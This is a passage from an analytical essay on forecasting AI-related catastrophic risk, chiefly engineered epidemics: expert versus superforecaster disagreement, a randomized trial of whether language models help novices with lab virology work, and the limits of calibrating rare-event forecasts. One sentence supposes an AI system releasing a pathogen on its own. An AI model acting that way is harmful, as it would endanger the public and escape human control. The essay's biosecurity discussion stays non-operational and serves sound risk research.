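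Saeri and colleagues' expert panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody took new precautions, and gave the other six more than 5%. If the risks were independent, these estimates would imply about an 89% chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030. The risks overlap heavily, so the panel's total could be much lower, but to be consistent it must be at least 21.5%, the estimate for the highest single risk. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%. The tournament defined a catastrophe as killing at least a tenth of humanity, so we can't tell from these figures whether experts have become more worried.

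MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, says that most risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. The paper, however, uses 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks, and warns that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below that level.

### Why the groups disagree

A common explanation is that superforecasters start from base rates (how often similar things have happened before), while specialists think about how the future might differ. The tournament's results on natural pathogens fit this explanation poorly. Teams usually put the historical rate of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. The superforecasters' median of 3.63% was about a sixth of that, and the experts' 8.14% was more than a third.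 Both groups thought medicine had made the historical rate a poor guide, and the superforecasters departed further from it.

People disagree about what to count when calculating base rates for deliberate attacks. Most tournament participants counted only attacks that had caused the stated harm, which usually gave a rate of zero. Others wanted to include failed or suspected attempts. Public records may also miss most cases. Righetti counts about eight publicly known US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists believed that more than ten people a year intended to use it.

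Another possible cause is *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from a text. Someone who has watched students struggle in a laboratory may doubt that a chatbot could replace a teacher. But specialists also disagree with each other about this. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to make a known virus outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could do it with online resources. Skeptics point to the months that supervised students need. Others reply that the best-known evidence dates from the 1980s and 1990s and that the work has since become easier.

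A panel of 12 experts put the success rate of highly skilled people at 55% to 75%, while answers to the 2025 survey implied about 11% for people with doctorates in laboratory biology. The gap may be partly because the 11% accounts for people who give up. Laboratory trials can settle some of this dispute, so it is one of the easier disagreements to resolve.

The tournament offers a rough test of whether different views on AI progress explain the gap between the two groups' forecasts about AI. After it ended, the organizers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully substitute for human labor. The superforecasters' median forecast of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, so the gap shrank from a factor of nine to a factor of six. It shrank to a factor of three when participants instead assumed that AI had caused extremely fast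 economic growth by 2070. Different views on progress therefore explain part of the disagreement, but the groups also disagree about what the same progress would lead to.

Selection probably contributes to the disagreement too, because people who think a danger is small rarely spend a career on it. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Of the 14 biology experts, eight were graduate students, and only one listed synthetic biology as their expertise. In 2025 the institute recruited more laboratory biologists, and the gap between experts and superforecasters largely disappeared. That fits the selection explanation, although the question had also changed.

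Selection may bias the superforecasters in the opposite direction. They earned the title on short-term questions, and people who expect little to change tend to do well on those. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that simple extrapolation did well on the tournament's early questions, partly because many were about unlikely events that did not happen. A habit of expecting little change might lead a forecaster to miss a real break from past trends.

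People who read the same reports and talk to the same colleagues also make the same mistakes. If each pair of forecasters has errors with a correlation of ρ, then n forecasters are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, a panel of 30 is worth about 3.1 independent people, and a panel of 80 is worth about 3.2. Nobody knows the real correlation, but the adversarial collaboration gives a reason to think it is substantial. For both sides, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI. Agreement within a group may therefore be weak evidence that the group is right.

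Participants may also have answered different questions. The tournament's biology experts expected 3.4 biological attacks with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, and the superforecasters expected 2. For attacks with more than 100,000 deaths, the experts' median was zero, while the superforecasters expected 0.038 by non-state attackers and 0.15 by states. Yet the experts thought an engineered pathogen was nearly four times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 as the superforecasters did. Williams suggests that some people may not have connected their overall forecasts with their forecasts of particular routes to disaster, or that experts had in mind a route the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own. The later date of the 2100 question could also explain part of the difference.

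### When the median is nobody's opinion

Comparing two groups' medians is useful only if each median describes its group reasonably well. In the survey that accompanied Righetti's risk model, both groups split between very low and very high answers on whether anyone already knows of a pathogen design that could start an epidemic. Comparing their medians would have missed this split within each group, which was the main disagreement.

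If five people answer 5% and five answer 95%, the median is 50%, which none of them believes. If one more person answers 95%, the median jumps to 95%, while the mean rises only to 54%. A policymaker who thinks both groups are equally likely to be right can reasonably use 50% as a probability, but it would be wrong to report that the experts themselves consider the odds even.

The split has a large effect on the final risk. Righetti gave the survey answers little weight and assumed a 40% chance that known designs could cause an epidemic. The model then multiplies this by a 50% chance that an attacker identifies a suitable one and an 80% chance that it spreads:

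0.40 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 16%

Righetti rounds this to about 20%. Replacing the 40% with the low camp's 5% gives 2%, and replacing it with the high camp's 95% gives 38%. With the model's baseline of 0.0081 attacks a year, the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.016% for the low camp and 0.31% for the high camp. The middle estimate of 0.13% is eight times the low camp's figure and less than half the high camp's.

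A median is safer to rely on when most answers lie near it. Readers can check this only if the researchers publish the individual answers, or at least a chart of them.

### Whose forecasts to use

One reason to give superforecasters more weight is their record of accuracy, which most specialists lack. Hadshar adds that they may be less prone to groupthink. In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' answers also tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a median estimate of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts as a whole.

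That top fifth was only five people, and predicting what others think is different from predicting what will happen. The two groups predicted experts' answers about equally well, but superforecasters scored better overall because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known. The Forecasting Research Institute later found no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and beliefs about existential risk, so the early results don't help much in choosing between the groups.

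Specialists' forecasts deserve more weight when the answer depends on facts that a careful outsider can't easily find. Specialists may know of unreported incidents, or know that an old obstacle has disappeared. In biology they often can't share such knowledge safely, so superforecasters may remain unpersuaded only because they haven't seen the best evidence. This argument is strongest for narrow questions about laboratory work. A virologist has no special insight into how many people want to cause an epidemic, and the number of attackers is one of the most uncertain parts of Righetti's model.

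Combining everyone's answers into one figure hides these choices. In the tournament, 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts answered the question about AI catastrophe, so a median of all their answers would mostly reflect whom the organizers had invited. A weighted average at least makes the judgment explicit. It is 4.6% if the experts' median gets a quarter of the weight and 9.5% if it gets three-quarters.

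Karger prefers to publish what each group thinks, so that people in a policy debate can say where they stand and why, while accepting that both groups may be wrong. Separate figures also let a policymaker see whether the disagreement affects the decision. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share, despite their very different forecasts. A precaution against engineered pathogens that is worthwhile at the superforecasters' 0.8% is also worthwhile at the experts' 3%. Policymakers have to decide which group to believe only when a precaution is worthwhile at 3% but not at 0.8%.

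## How the forecasts compared with results

Nobody can score a forecast about an epidemic in 2028 yet, but forecasters in the same research also predicted outcomes that are now known. For example, they underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory.

### Tests that AI passed early

The median respondent in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey expected AI to match the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Most experts expected the capabilities the survey asked about to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but a second one, strong performance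 on long written questions about biological threats, had probably arrived by the time the institute published its results in July.

A median date allows some chance of an early result. Suppose that in January 2025 a forecaster gave even odds that AI would pass by January 2031, and assumed the chance was the same in every month until it did. Her forecast would imply about a 3% chance of AI passing in the first three months. One such surprise could be bad luck, and a second early result adds little evidence of poor forecasting, because the same progress in AI probably produced both.

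So little time passed that misjudging the speed of progress can hardly explain all of the participants' error. Many must also have misjudged how good models already were, or how hard the test was for a machine. Organizers could prevent some of these mistakes by first running the test on current models and showing participants the scores.

The 2022 tournament covers a longer period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four of the 38 were about AI's results on mathematics problems (MATH), academic multiple-choice questions (MMLU), questions about long texts (QuALITY) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

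| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the other group did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65. This product overstates the evidence for the experts' judgment because the questions are closely related, and anyone who expected fast progress would have done well on all four.

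On climate technology, the experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters and less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much. The experts predicted faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, and were more accurate only in the one that changed quickly.

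Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. Individual participants failed to beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

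The underestimates of AI affect baseline epidemic forecasts the most, because someone who thinks a dangerous capability is many years away will give it little weight. They matter less for forecasts that assume AI has passed a test, since those don't depend on when the forecaster expected that to happen.

### The laboratory trial

From June to August 2025, Active Site tested whether language models help novices with real laboratory work. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates. Hong and colleagues write that Active Site randomly chose 77 participants to have access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet, and Active Site blocked AI tools on their devices.

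All participants received four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to groups, so that the comparison would not depend on who already knew how to use them. They then had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, with objectives but no instructions. The scientists who judged their work did not know which group it came from.

The main measure was whether a person completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks represent making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions were counted as failures.

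Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, based on pilot simulations:

| Task | Without models: planned | Without models: actual | With models: planned | With models: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

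The planners overestimated the results on the last two tasks by a wide margin. They also expected models to help most with assembling DNA and least with growing cells. The group with models did slightly worse than the group without them at assembling DNA, and 14 points better at growing cells.

Other results suggest a small benefit from the models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the group with models had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the group with models had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because nobody can complete a late step without completing the earlier ones, so an early lead carries through the rest.

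The clearest single result is for growing cells. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). The researchers tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in ten.

### What forecasters had predicted

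The Forecasting Research Institute had asked the 77 people in its later survey to predict the main result. The table gives their median forecasts and the gain and ratio calculated from those medians. The last row shows approximate 95% confidence intervals for the trial's results.

| | Success without models | Success with models | Gain from models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.25 |
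| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.33 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |
| 95% interval | 2.8% to 14.5% | 2.0% to 12.6% | −9.9 to 6.9 points | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The forecast of 27% was clearly wrong. If the true success rate with models had been 27%, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, the chance would still have been only about one in 280. For the internet-only group, the results are consistent with the overall forecast of 12%, because a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time, but they are not consistent with the virologists' forecast of 30%.

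The trial provides much weaker evidence about the ratio. All three ratios in the table lie within the interval for the ratio, although all three gains lie outside the interval for the gain. This is possible because success was so rare. If 5% of people succeed without models, multiplying that by 2.25 adds only about six percentage points. With so few successes, a handful of people can also change the ratio greatly. If two more people had succeeded with models and two fewer without, the ratio would have been about 2.

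The trial rules out the large percentage-point gains that forecasters expected, but it can't rule out a doubling of the share of people who can do the laboratory work. This makes the trial harder to use in a risk model, where such a doubling would double the modeled risk from that group.

### A trial too small for its result

The *power* of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Hong and colleagues chose about 75 people per group to have 90% power if the success rates were 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculate that at the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate to about 12%, and the trial would have missed an increase of that size nearly two times out of three.

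By the usual formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have 90% power to detect a doubling from 6.6%. Easier tasks or more time would also help, because differences between groups are hard to detect when almost everyone fails.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. They put the probability that the effect on a typical task is positive at 85.5%.

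The pooled estimate is probably the best single summary of the trial, but it deserves less confidence than the main result. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and its estimate for the core tasks relies heavily on results from easier ones. The forecast ratio of 2.25 falls inside both intervals, but near the top.

### Which forecasters did best

Superforecasters' predictions were closest to both actual success rates, followed by those of biosecurity experts and then virologists. This is surprising because virologists know the work best. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners, or were thinking of their own students, who get help when they are stuck.

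The statistical evidence for the order of the groups is weak. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared the virologists' forecasts with everyone else's, the p-value was 0.065 for the group with models and 0.179 for the group without. For the comparison of superforecasters with all the experts, the p-values were 0.239 and 0.727. None of these meets the usual 0.05 threshold. The institute also redrew its sample of forecasters at random many times. The groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the draws, but a different sample could well change it.

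Which group forecast best also depends on the measure. Virologists were furthest from both success rates, but their forecasts implied a ratio of 1.33, almost exactly the pooled estimate for the core tasks. They seem to have judged reasonably well how much a chatbot would help, but very poorly how novices would do on their own.

The institute also scored everyone on 12 related questions. The 15 most accurate forecasters were 10 superforecasters and 5 biosecurity experts. An even spread across the groups would have been about six superforecasters, six biosecurity experts and three virologists. But all 12 questions concerned the same trial, in which nearly everything turned out lower than expected, so anyone who usually gives low numbers would have done well on most of them. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' low numbers made them less accurate on AI benchmarks. The same habit may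 have happened to make them more accurate on this trial.

### How the result changed forecasts of an epidemic

Learning the trial's result lowered the median forecast probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again three months after the first survey, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

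A small change in the outbreak forecast is reasonable because the trial tested novices using mid-2025 models, while the forecast concerned 2028 and also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by skilled people. The institute notes that respondents lowered their forecasts of what novices could do in the laboratory by considerably more than their forecasts of an outbreak.

The institute also asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median forecast of yearly risk was 0.3% if 5% of the people with models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. Each additional ten percentage points of success therefore raised the forecast by about 0.2 percentage points.

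These answers fit poorly with the first survey. Before the trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of the people with models to succeed but put the outbreak risk at only 0.3%, less than half the 0.7% forecast for an imagined trial with a 25% success rate. The mismatch could arise because the two medians come from different people, or because a strong result in 2026 might suggest that models would be even better by 2028. But forecasters may also react more to a result when a question asks them to assume it than when they already expect it. If so, conditional forecasts exaggerate how much people would change their minds when the result arrives.

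### Evidence or conformity

The second round of epidemic forecasts was much less spread out than the first. The institute suggests that the additional information built consensus. But forecasters had seen both the trial result and each other's forecasts by then, so either could have narrowed the spread.

The result probably settled some disagreement, because the trial measured novices' ability without AI. Righetti, a senior author on the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that this ability had been a major point of dispute.

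But most of the disagreement about an epidemic concerns other things, such as how many people would attempt an attack, and the trial provided no information about those. In Righetti's own risk model, most of the uncertainty would remain even if one group's laboratory success were measured exactly. The trial tested novices and left their success rate uncertain, so it should have narrowed the forecasts even less. Much of the narrowing therefore probably came from forecasters seeing other people's numbers.

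Moving toward other people's forecasts can be sensible, since they may know something useful, but the resulting agreement is not independent confirmation. Some of the narrowing could also have come from the 12 people who did not return, if their forecasts were unusually high or low. An organizer could separate the effect of the trial result from the effect of seeing other forecasts by showing everyone the result but showing the other forecasts to only a randomly chosen half.

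### Large gains on a computer

A second study of novices found a large effect, which the laboratory trial had not. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports on 57 people who worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Access to language models raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%.

The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The accuracy figures imply an increase of about three and a half times. On the virology troubleshooting test, novices averaged 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them. Experts who could use the internet but not AI averaged 22.2%.

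The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's. Ten people without a science background did most of the written tasks, alternating between working with models and without them. The other 47, who could program, usually did one task each, either with models or without. Some questions were available online, and a few participants found them. These flaws could affect the size of the gain but seem unlikely to account for all of it.

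The one exception was a long virology task, on which people with models averaged 53.4% and people without them averaged 58.2%. The researchers had given both groups the scientific paper the task was based on, and they suspect that models help less when nobody has to search for the key source.

Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% without help, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%. Novices sometimes didn't ask for what the model could provide, or didn't trust a correct answer.

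### Why the two errors went in opposite directions

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, compares the two novice studies and calls them the most rigorous attempts yet to study AI biosecurity risk empirically. Together with the virology test, they show how a model's knowledge gets lost before it can produce a laboratory result. On the test, the model answers a question written by an expert. In the computer study, a novice is still given the question but has to use the model's answer. In the laboratory, the novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, judge the advice and carry it out by hand.

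Forecasters in 2025 had good reason to expect models to help novices more than they did in the trial, because models had already beaten specialists on virology questions. People in the trial also expected models to help. Hong and colleagues found that over the eight weeks, participants without models became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those with models came to think it was helping less. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

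Forecasters also tend to expect too large an effect from an experiment. Hong and colleagues cite earlier research in which forecasters, on average, overestimated the effects of treatments in social science studies. Someone who raised their estimates after underestimating AI on a benchmark could therefore do worse when next predicting the effect of an experiment.

Hands-on skill may explain less of the gap than it first appeared to. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported on SecureBio and RAND's analysis of the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. This analysis covered a planning step in assembling DNA that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had recorded that 56 people with models got this step right and 12 of them completed the whole task, which suggested that most of the 56 had failed in the lab work.

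The notebooks, however, showed that many of these people had requested the right materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. The models had often given bad advice on this step. By the new count, only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. That rate may be too high for novices in general, since the people who planned correctly were probably more able than the rest. Still, it suggests that better advice could have helped more people than the original figures implied.

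### What newer models might change

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Those improvements could raise success rates. By a rough calculation, if all 60 people who had requested materials had planned correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. One in three of those 12 also completed the other core tasks. If the same proportion of the 25 had done so, the share completing all three core tasks would have been about 11%, roughly double the actual 5.2%.

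Forecasters expected fewer people to succeed after learning the 2025 result. The median forecaster then predicted that 7% of people with models would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, a narrower range than the trial could measure reliably. With 77 people in the group, only a result of exactly five successes would fall in that range, and this would happen less than a fifth of the time even if the true rate were 7%.

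Active Site plans to repeat the trial, but no repeat with 2026 models appears to have been published by late November. Most of the newer evidence comes from tests without novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's latest biology tests, which include predicting the results of 21 unpublished experiments and doing simulated laboratory work. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to matter most for real risks. These results make greater uplift more plausible, but in 2025 strong test scores led forecasters to overestimate uplift.

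Righetti, writing for METR, proposes running trials about every six months to check what the benchmarks seem to show. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models appeared while it was running. Later trials should be quicker, and adding another model costs little once the participants are in place. A trial may also understate what a model can do for a determined user. For example, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work, although those who uploaded more pictures were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

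Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a developer can largely reverse, where a few months of extra risk may be tolerable. The proposal therefore doesn't cover published weights.

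## Calibration for events that have rarely or never happened

A year without a man-made epidemic is almost equally likely whether the yearly risk is 0.3% or 1.5%, so forecasters won't find out whether 0.3% was right. They did find out within months whether they were right about a virology test or a laboratory trial, but anyone who relies on their estimate for an epidemic is assuming that skill on ordinary questions carries over to very unlikely events.

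### Skill shown on likelier events

In 2022 Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme events, and several colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade", arguing that success in tournaments does not show that anyone can judge catastrophic risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the tournaments were never meant to show this. The organizers chose questions for which they expected probabilities between 10% and 90%, since nearly everyone gets the more extreme ones right.

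But Tetlock and colleagues conceded that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events get rarer. At the time, nobody had tested how quickly it falls.

Even undiminished skill would achieve less with rare events. In an illustration based on tournament results, Tetlock and colleagues suppose that a superforecaster who raises an alarm before half of the events that happen also raises one before 16% of those that don't. For an ordinary forecaster, the false-alarm rate is 31%. If the same skill applied to an epidemic with a yearly risk of 0.3%, the chance of an epidemic after a superforecaster's alarm would be

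(0.003 × 0.50) / (0.003 × 0.50 + 0.997 × 0.16) = 0.93%

After an ordinary forecaster's alarm, the estimated risk would be 0.48%. The superforecaster's alarm triples the estimated risk, which may justify a small precaution, but more than 99 in 100 such alarms would be false.

### What quiet years and scores can show

If the yearly risk is constant, the evidence from n years without an epidemic favors 0.3% over 1.5% by a factor of

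(0.997 / 0.985)ⁿ

| Years without an epidemic | Probability if the risk is 0.3% | Probability if the risk is 1.5% | Factor favoring 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 86% | 1.13 |
| 50 | 86% | 47% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 74% | 22% | 3.4 |
| 247 | 48% | 2.4% | 20 |

Someone who began by thinking annual risks of 0.3% and 1.5% equally plausible would, after ten years without an epidemic, give the lower risk a probability of 53%. It would take about 247 such years to favor the lower risk by a factor of 20, which is fairly strong evidence. A single epidemic would favor the higher risk by a factor of five, canceling the evidence from about 133 years without one. The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same, but it is likely to change while AI is improving.

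Scoring rules have the same problem. If the true risk is 1.5%, a forecaster who says 1.5% has an expected Brier score of 0.014775, and one who says 0.3% has an expected score of 0.014919. The difference is (0.015 − 0.003)², or 0.000144. Saying 70% when the true risk is 60% raises the expected score by 0.01, about 70 times as much. A fivefold error about the risk of an epidemic therefore hardly affects a forecaster's average score.

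The logarithmic score penalizes the same error more, by about 0.012, but chance can still easily obscure the difference. Suppose the two forecasters answered many independent questions about events that each had a true probability of 1.5%, with one always saying 1.5% and the other always saying 0.3%. For a 95% chance that the accurate forecaster scores better, they would need about 700 questions under the logarithmic rule and a little over 1,000 under the Brier rule. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions across all subjects.

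### How the question changes the answer

Small probabilities also depend heavily on how the organizer asks for them. After the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute described one reason in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. People usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but they give it too much weight when asked to think about it, so asking may itself raise their estimates.

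Rounding is a simpler problem. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) found that sorting 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into a few broad categories made them less accurate. Rounding does far more damage near zero. A person who thinks in whole percentages has to turn a 0.3% chance of an epidemic into either 0%, which treats it as impossible, or 1%, which more than triples the estimate.

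Asking about a longer period reduces the relative error from rounding small probabilities. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* (2025) covers almost five years, up to January 2030, and takes answers on a scale from 0% to 100%. A constant risk of 0.3% a year comes to about 1.5% over five years, and rounding that to 1% or 2% changes it by only a third. The question also counts animal and plant diseases, so its answers aren't comparable with the 2025 survey's.

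Readers also struggle with small percentages. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends expected frequencies for risks below 1%, such as 3 in 1,000 and 15 in 1,000 instead of 0.3% and 1.5%. It warns against comparing "1 in 500" with "1 in 700", because some readers take the larger number to mean the larger risk.

Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities doesn't always help experts answer. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get probabilities from cancer specialists in the Netherlands. The specialists were uncomfortable marking a line from 0 to 1, and seemed to space their marks to look neat. The researchers then asked them to picture 100 patients with certain characteristics, but the cancer was so uncommon there that the specialists found this very hard or impossible. Experts would surely find it no easier to picture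 1,000 years in which novices have access to a future AI model.

Showing people the probabilities of other unlikely events can greatly change their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause (750,000 times lower) and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI (600,000 times lower).

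The follow-up changed both the examples and the answer format, so we can't tell how much each contributed. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that when the institute removed the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that the risk was tiny. At the time of the interview, the institute had not yet tried the experiment on superforecasters or specialists, who are used to probabilities and would probably change their answers less. But even a shift a hundredth as large as the public's would change their estimates by a factor of several thousand, much more than the fivefold difference between 0.3% and 1.5%.

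Splitting an event into parts can raise or lower its estimated probability. When an organizer lists separate ways the event could happen, people tend to give a higher total, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. Someone who puts the overall risk of a man-made epidemic at 0.3% might, if asked separately about states, terrorist groups, lone attackers, laboratory accidents and everything else, give each 0.1% because it is the smallest number that comes to mind, for a total of 0.5%. Splitting a single attack into successive steps tends to lower the estimate. Six steps with a 50% chance each give an overall chance of 1.6%, and a person who thinks 50% is cautious for each step may not notice how small the product is. A survey of routes and a model of steps can therefore produce different estimates even if the same people supply the numbers for both.

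### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base decisions on numbers like these. Kapoor also led the earlier work on marginal risk. The essay is about human extinction, but much of it applies to man-made epidemics. They accept that unique events can have probabilities, but object to using the numbers in public policy when nobody can justify them to a skeptic. They identify three ways a forecaster might try to justify them.

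One way to estimate the probability of an event that has rarely or never happened is to use a base rate. A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the choice of which drivers count as similar might change its estimate by 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have used the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI system or lose control of it.

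A forecaster can also use a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates an asteroid's size to how often asteroids that large hit and how much damage they do. No comparable theory covers technological progress and government.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, backed by a record of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this is enough, because accurate election forecasts wouldn't make someone credible about an alien landing. They also point out that in the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

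Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case she reports 1%. Their forecasts differ on only one question in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point, so luck on the other questions hides the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster got the better logarithmic score, and a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating very small risks is impossible to detect.

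This goes too far, because the numbers are so large partly as a result of giving the two forecasters different sets of questions. If they answered the same ones, their luck on the questions where they agree would cancel out, and on the order of 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A cruder test needs even fewer. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and her forecasts are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of the events happens.

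Researchers could identify people who greatly overestimate small risks if they had hundreds of suitable questions. They don't have that many for man-made epidemics, where the objection about base rates is the stronger one, though it is less severe than for extinction. Natural outbreaks provide evidence about how diseases spread, and past plots provide some evidence about how often people attempt attacks, but neither shows what would happen when many people have access to a very capable AI model.

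Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks, and the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% if the event happens. An uncertain forecaster therefore has reason to report a number toward the top of her range. If she thinks 0.1% and 1% are equally likely to be the true risk, she gets the best expected score by saying 0.55%, their mean. This answer is reasonable because expected harm also depends on the mean.

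Forecasts of rare events may also be too low. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) argues that errors in a model often lead forecasters to underestimate the probability of events that the model rates as unlikely. Leaving out a route to an attack is one such error.

### What JASON said about rare events

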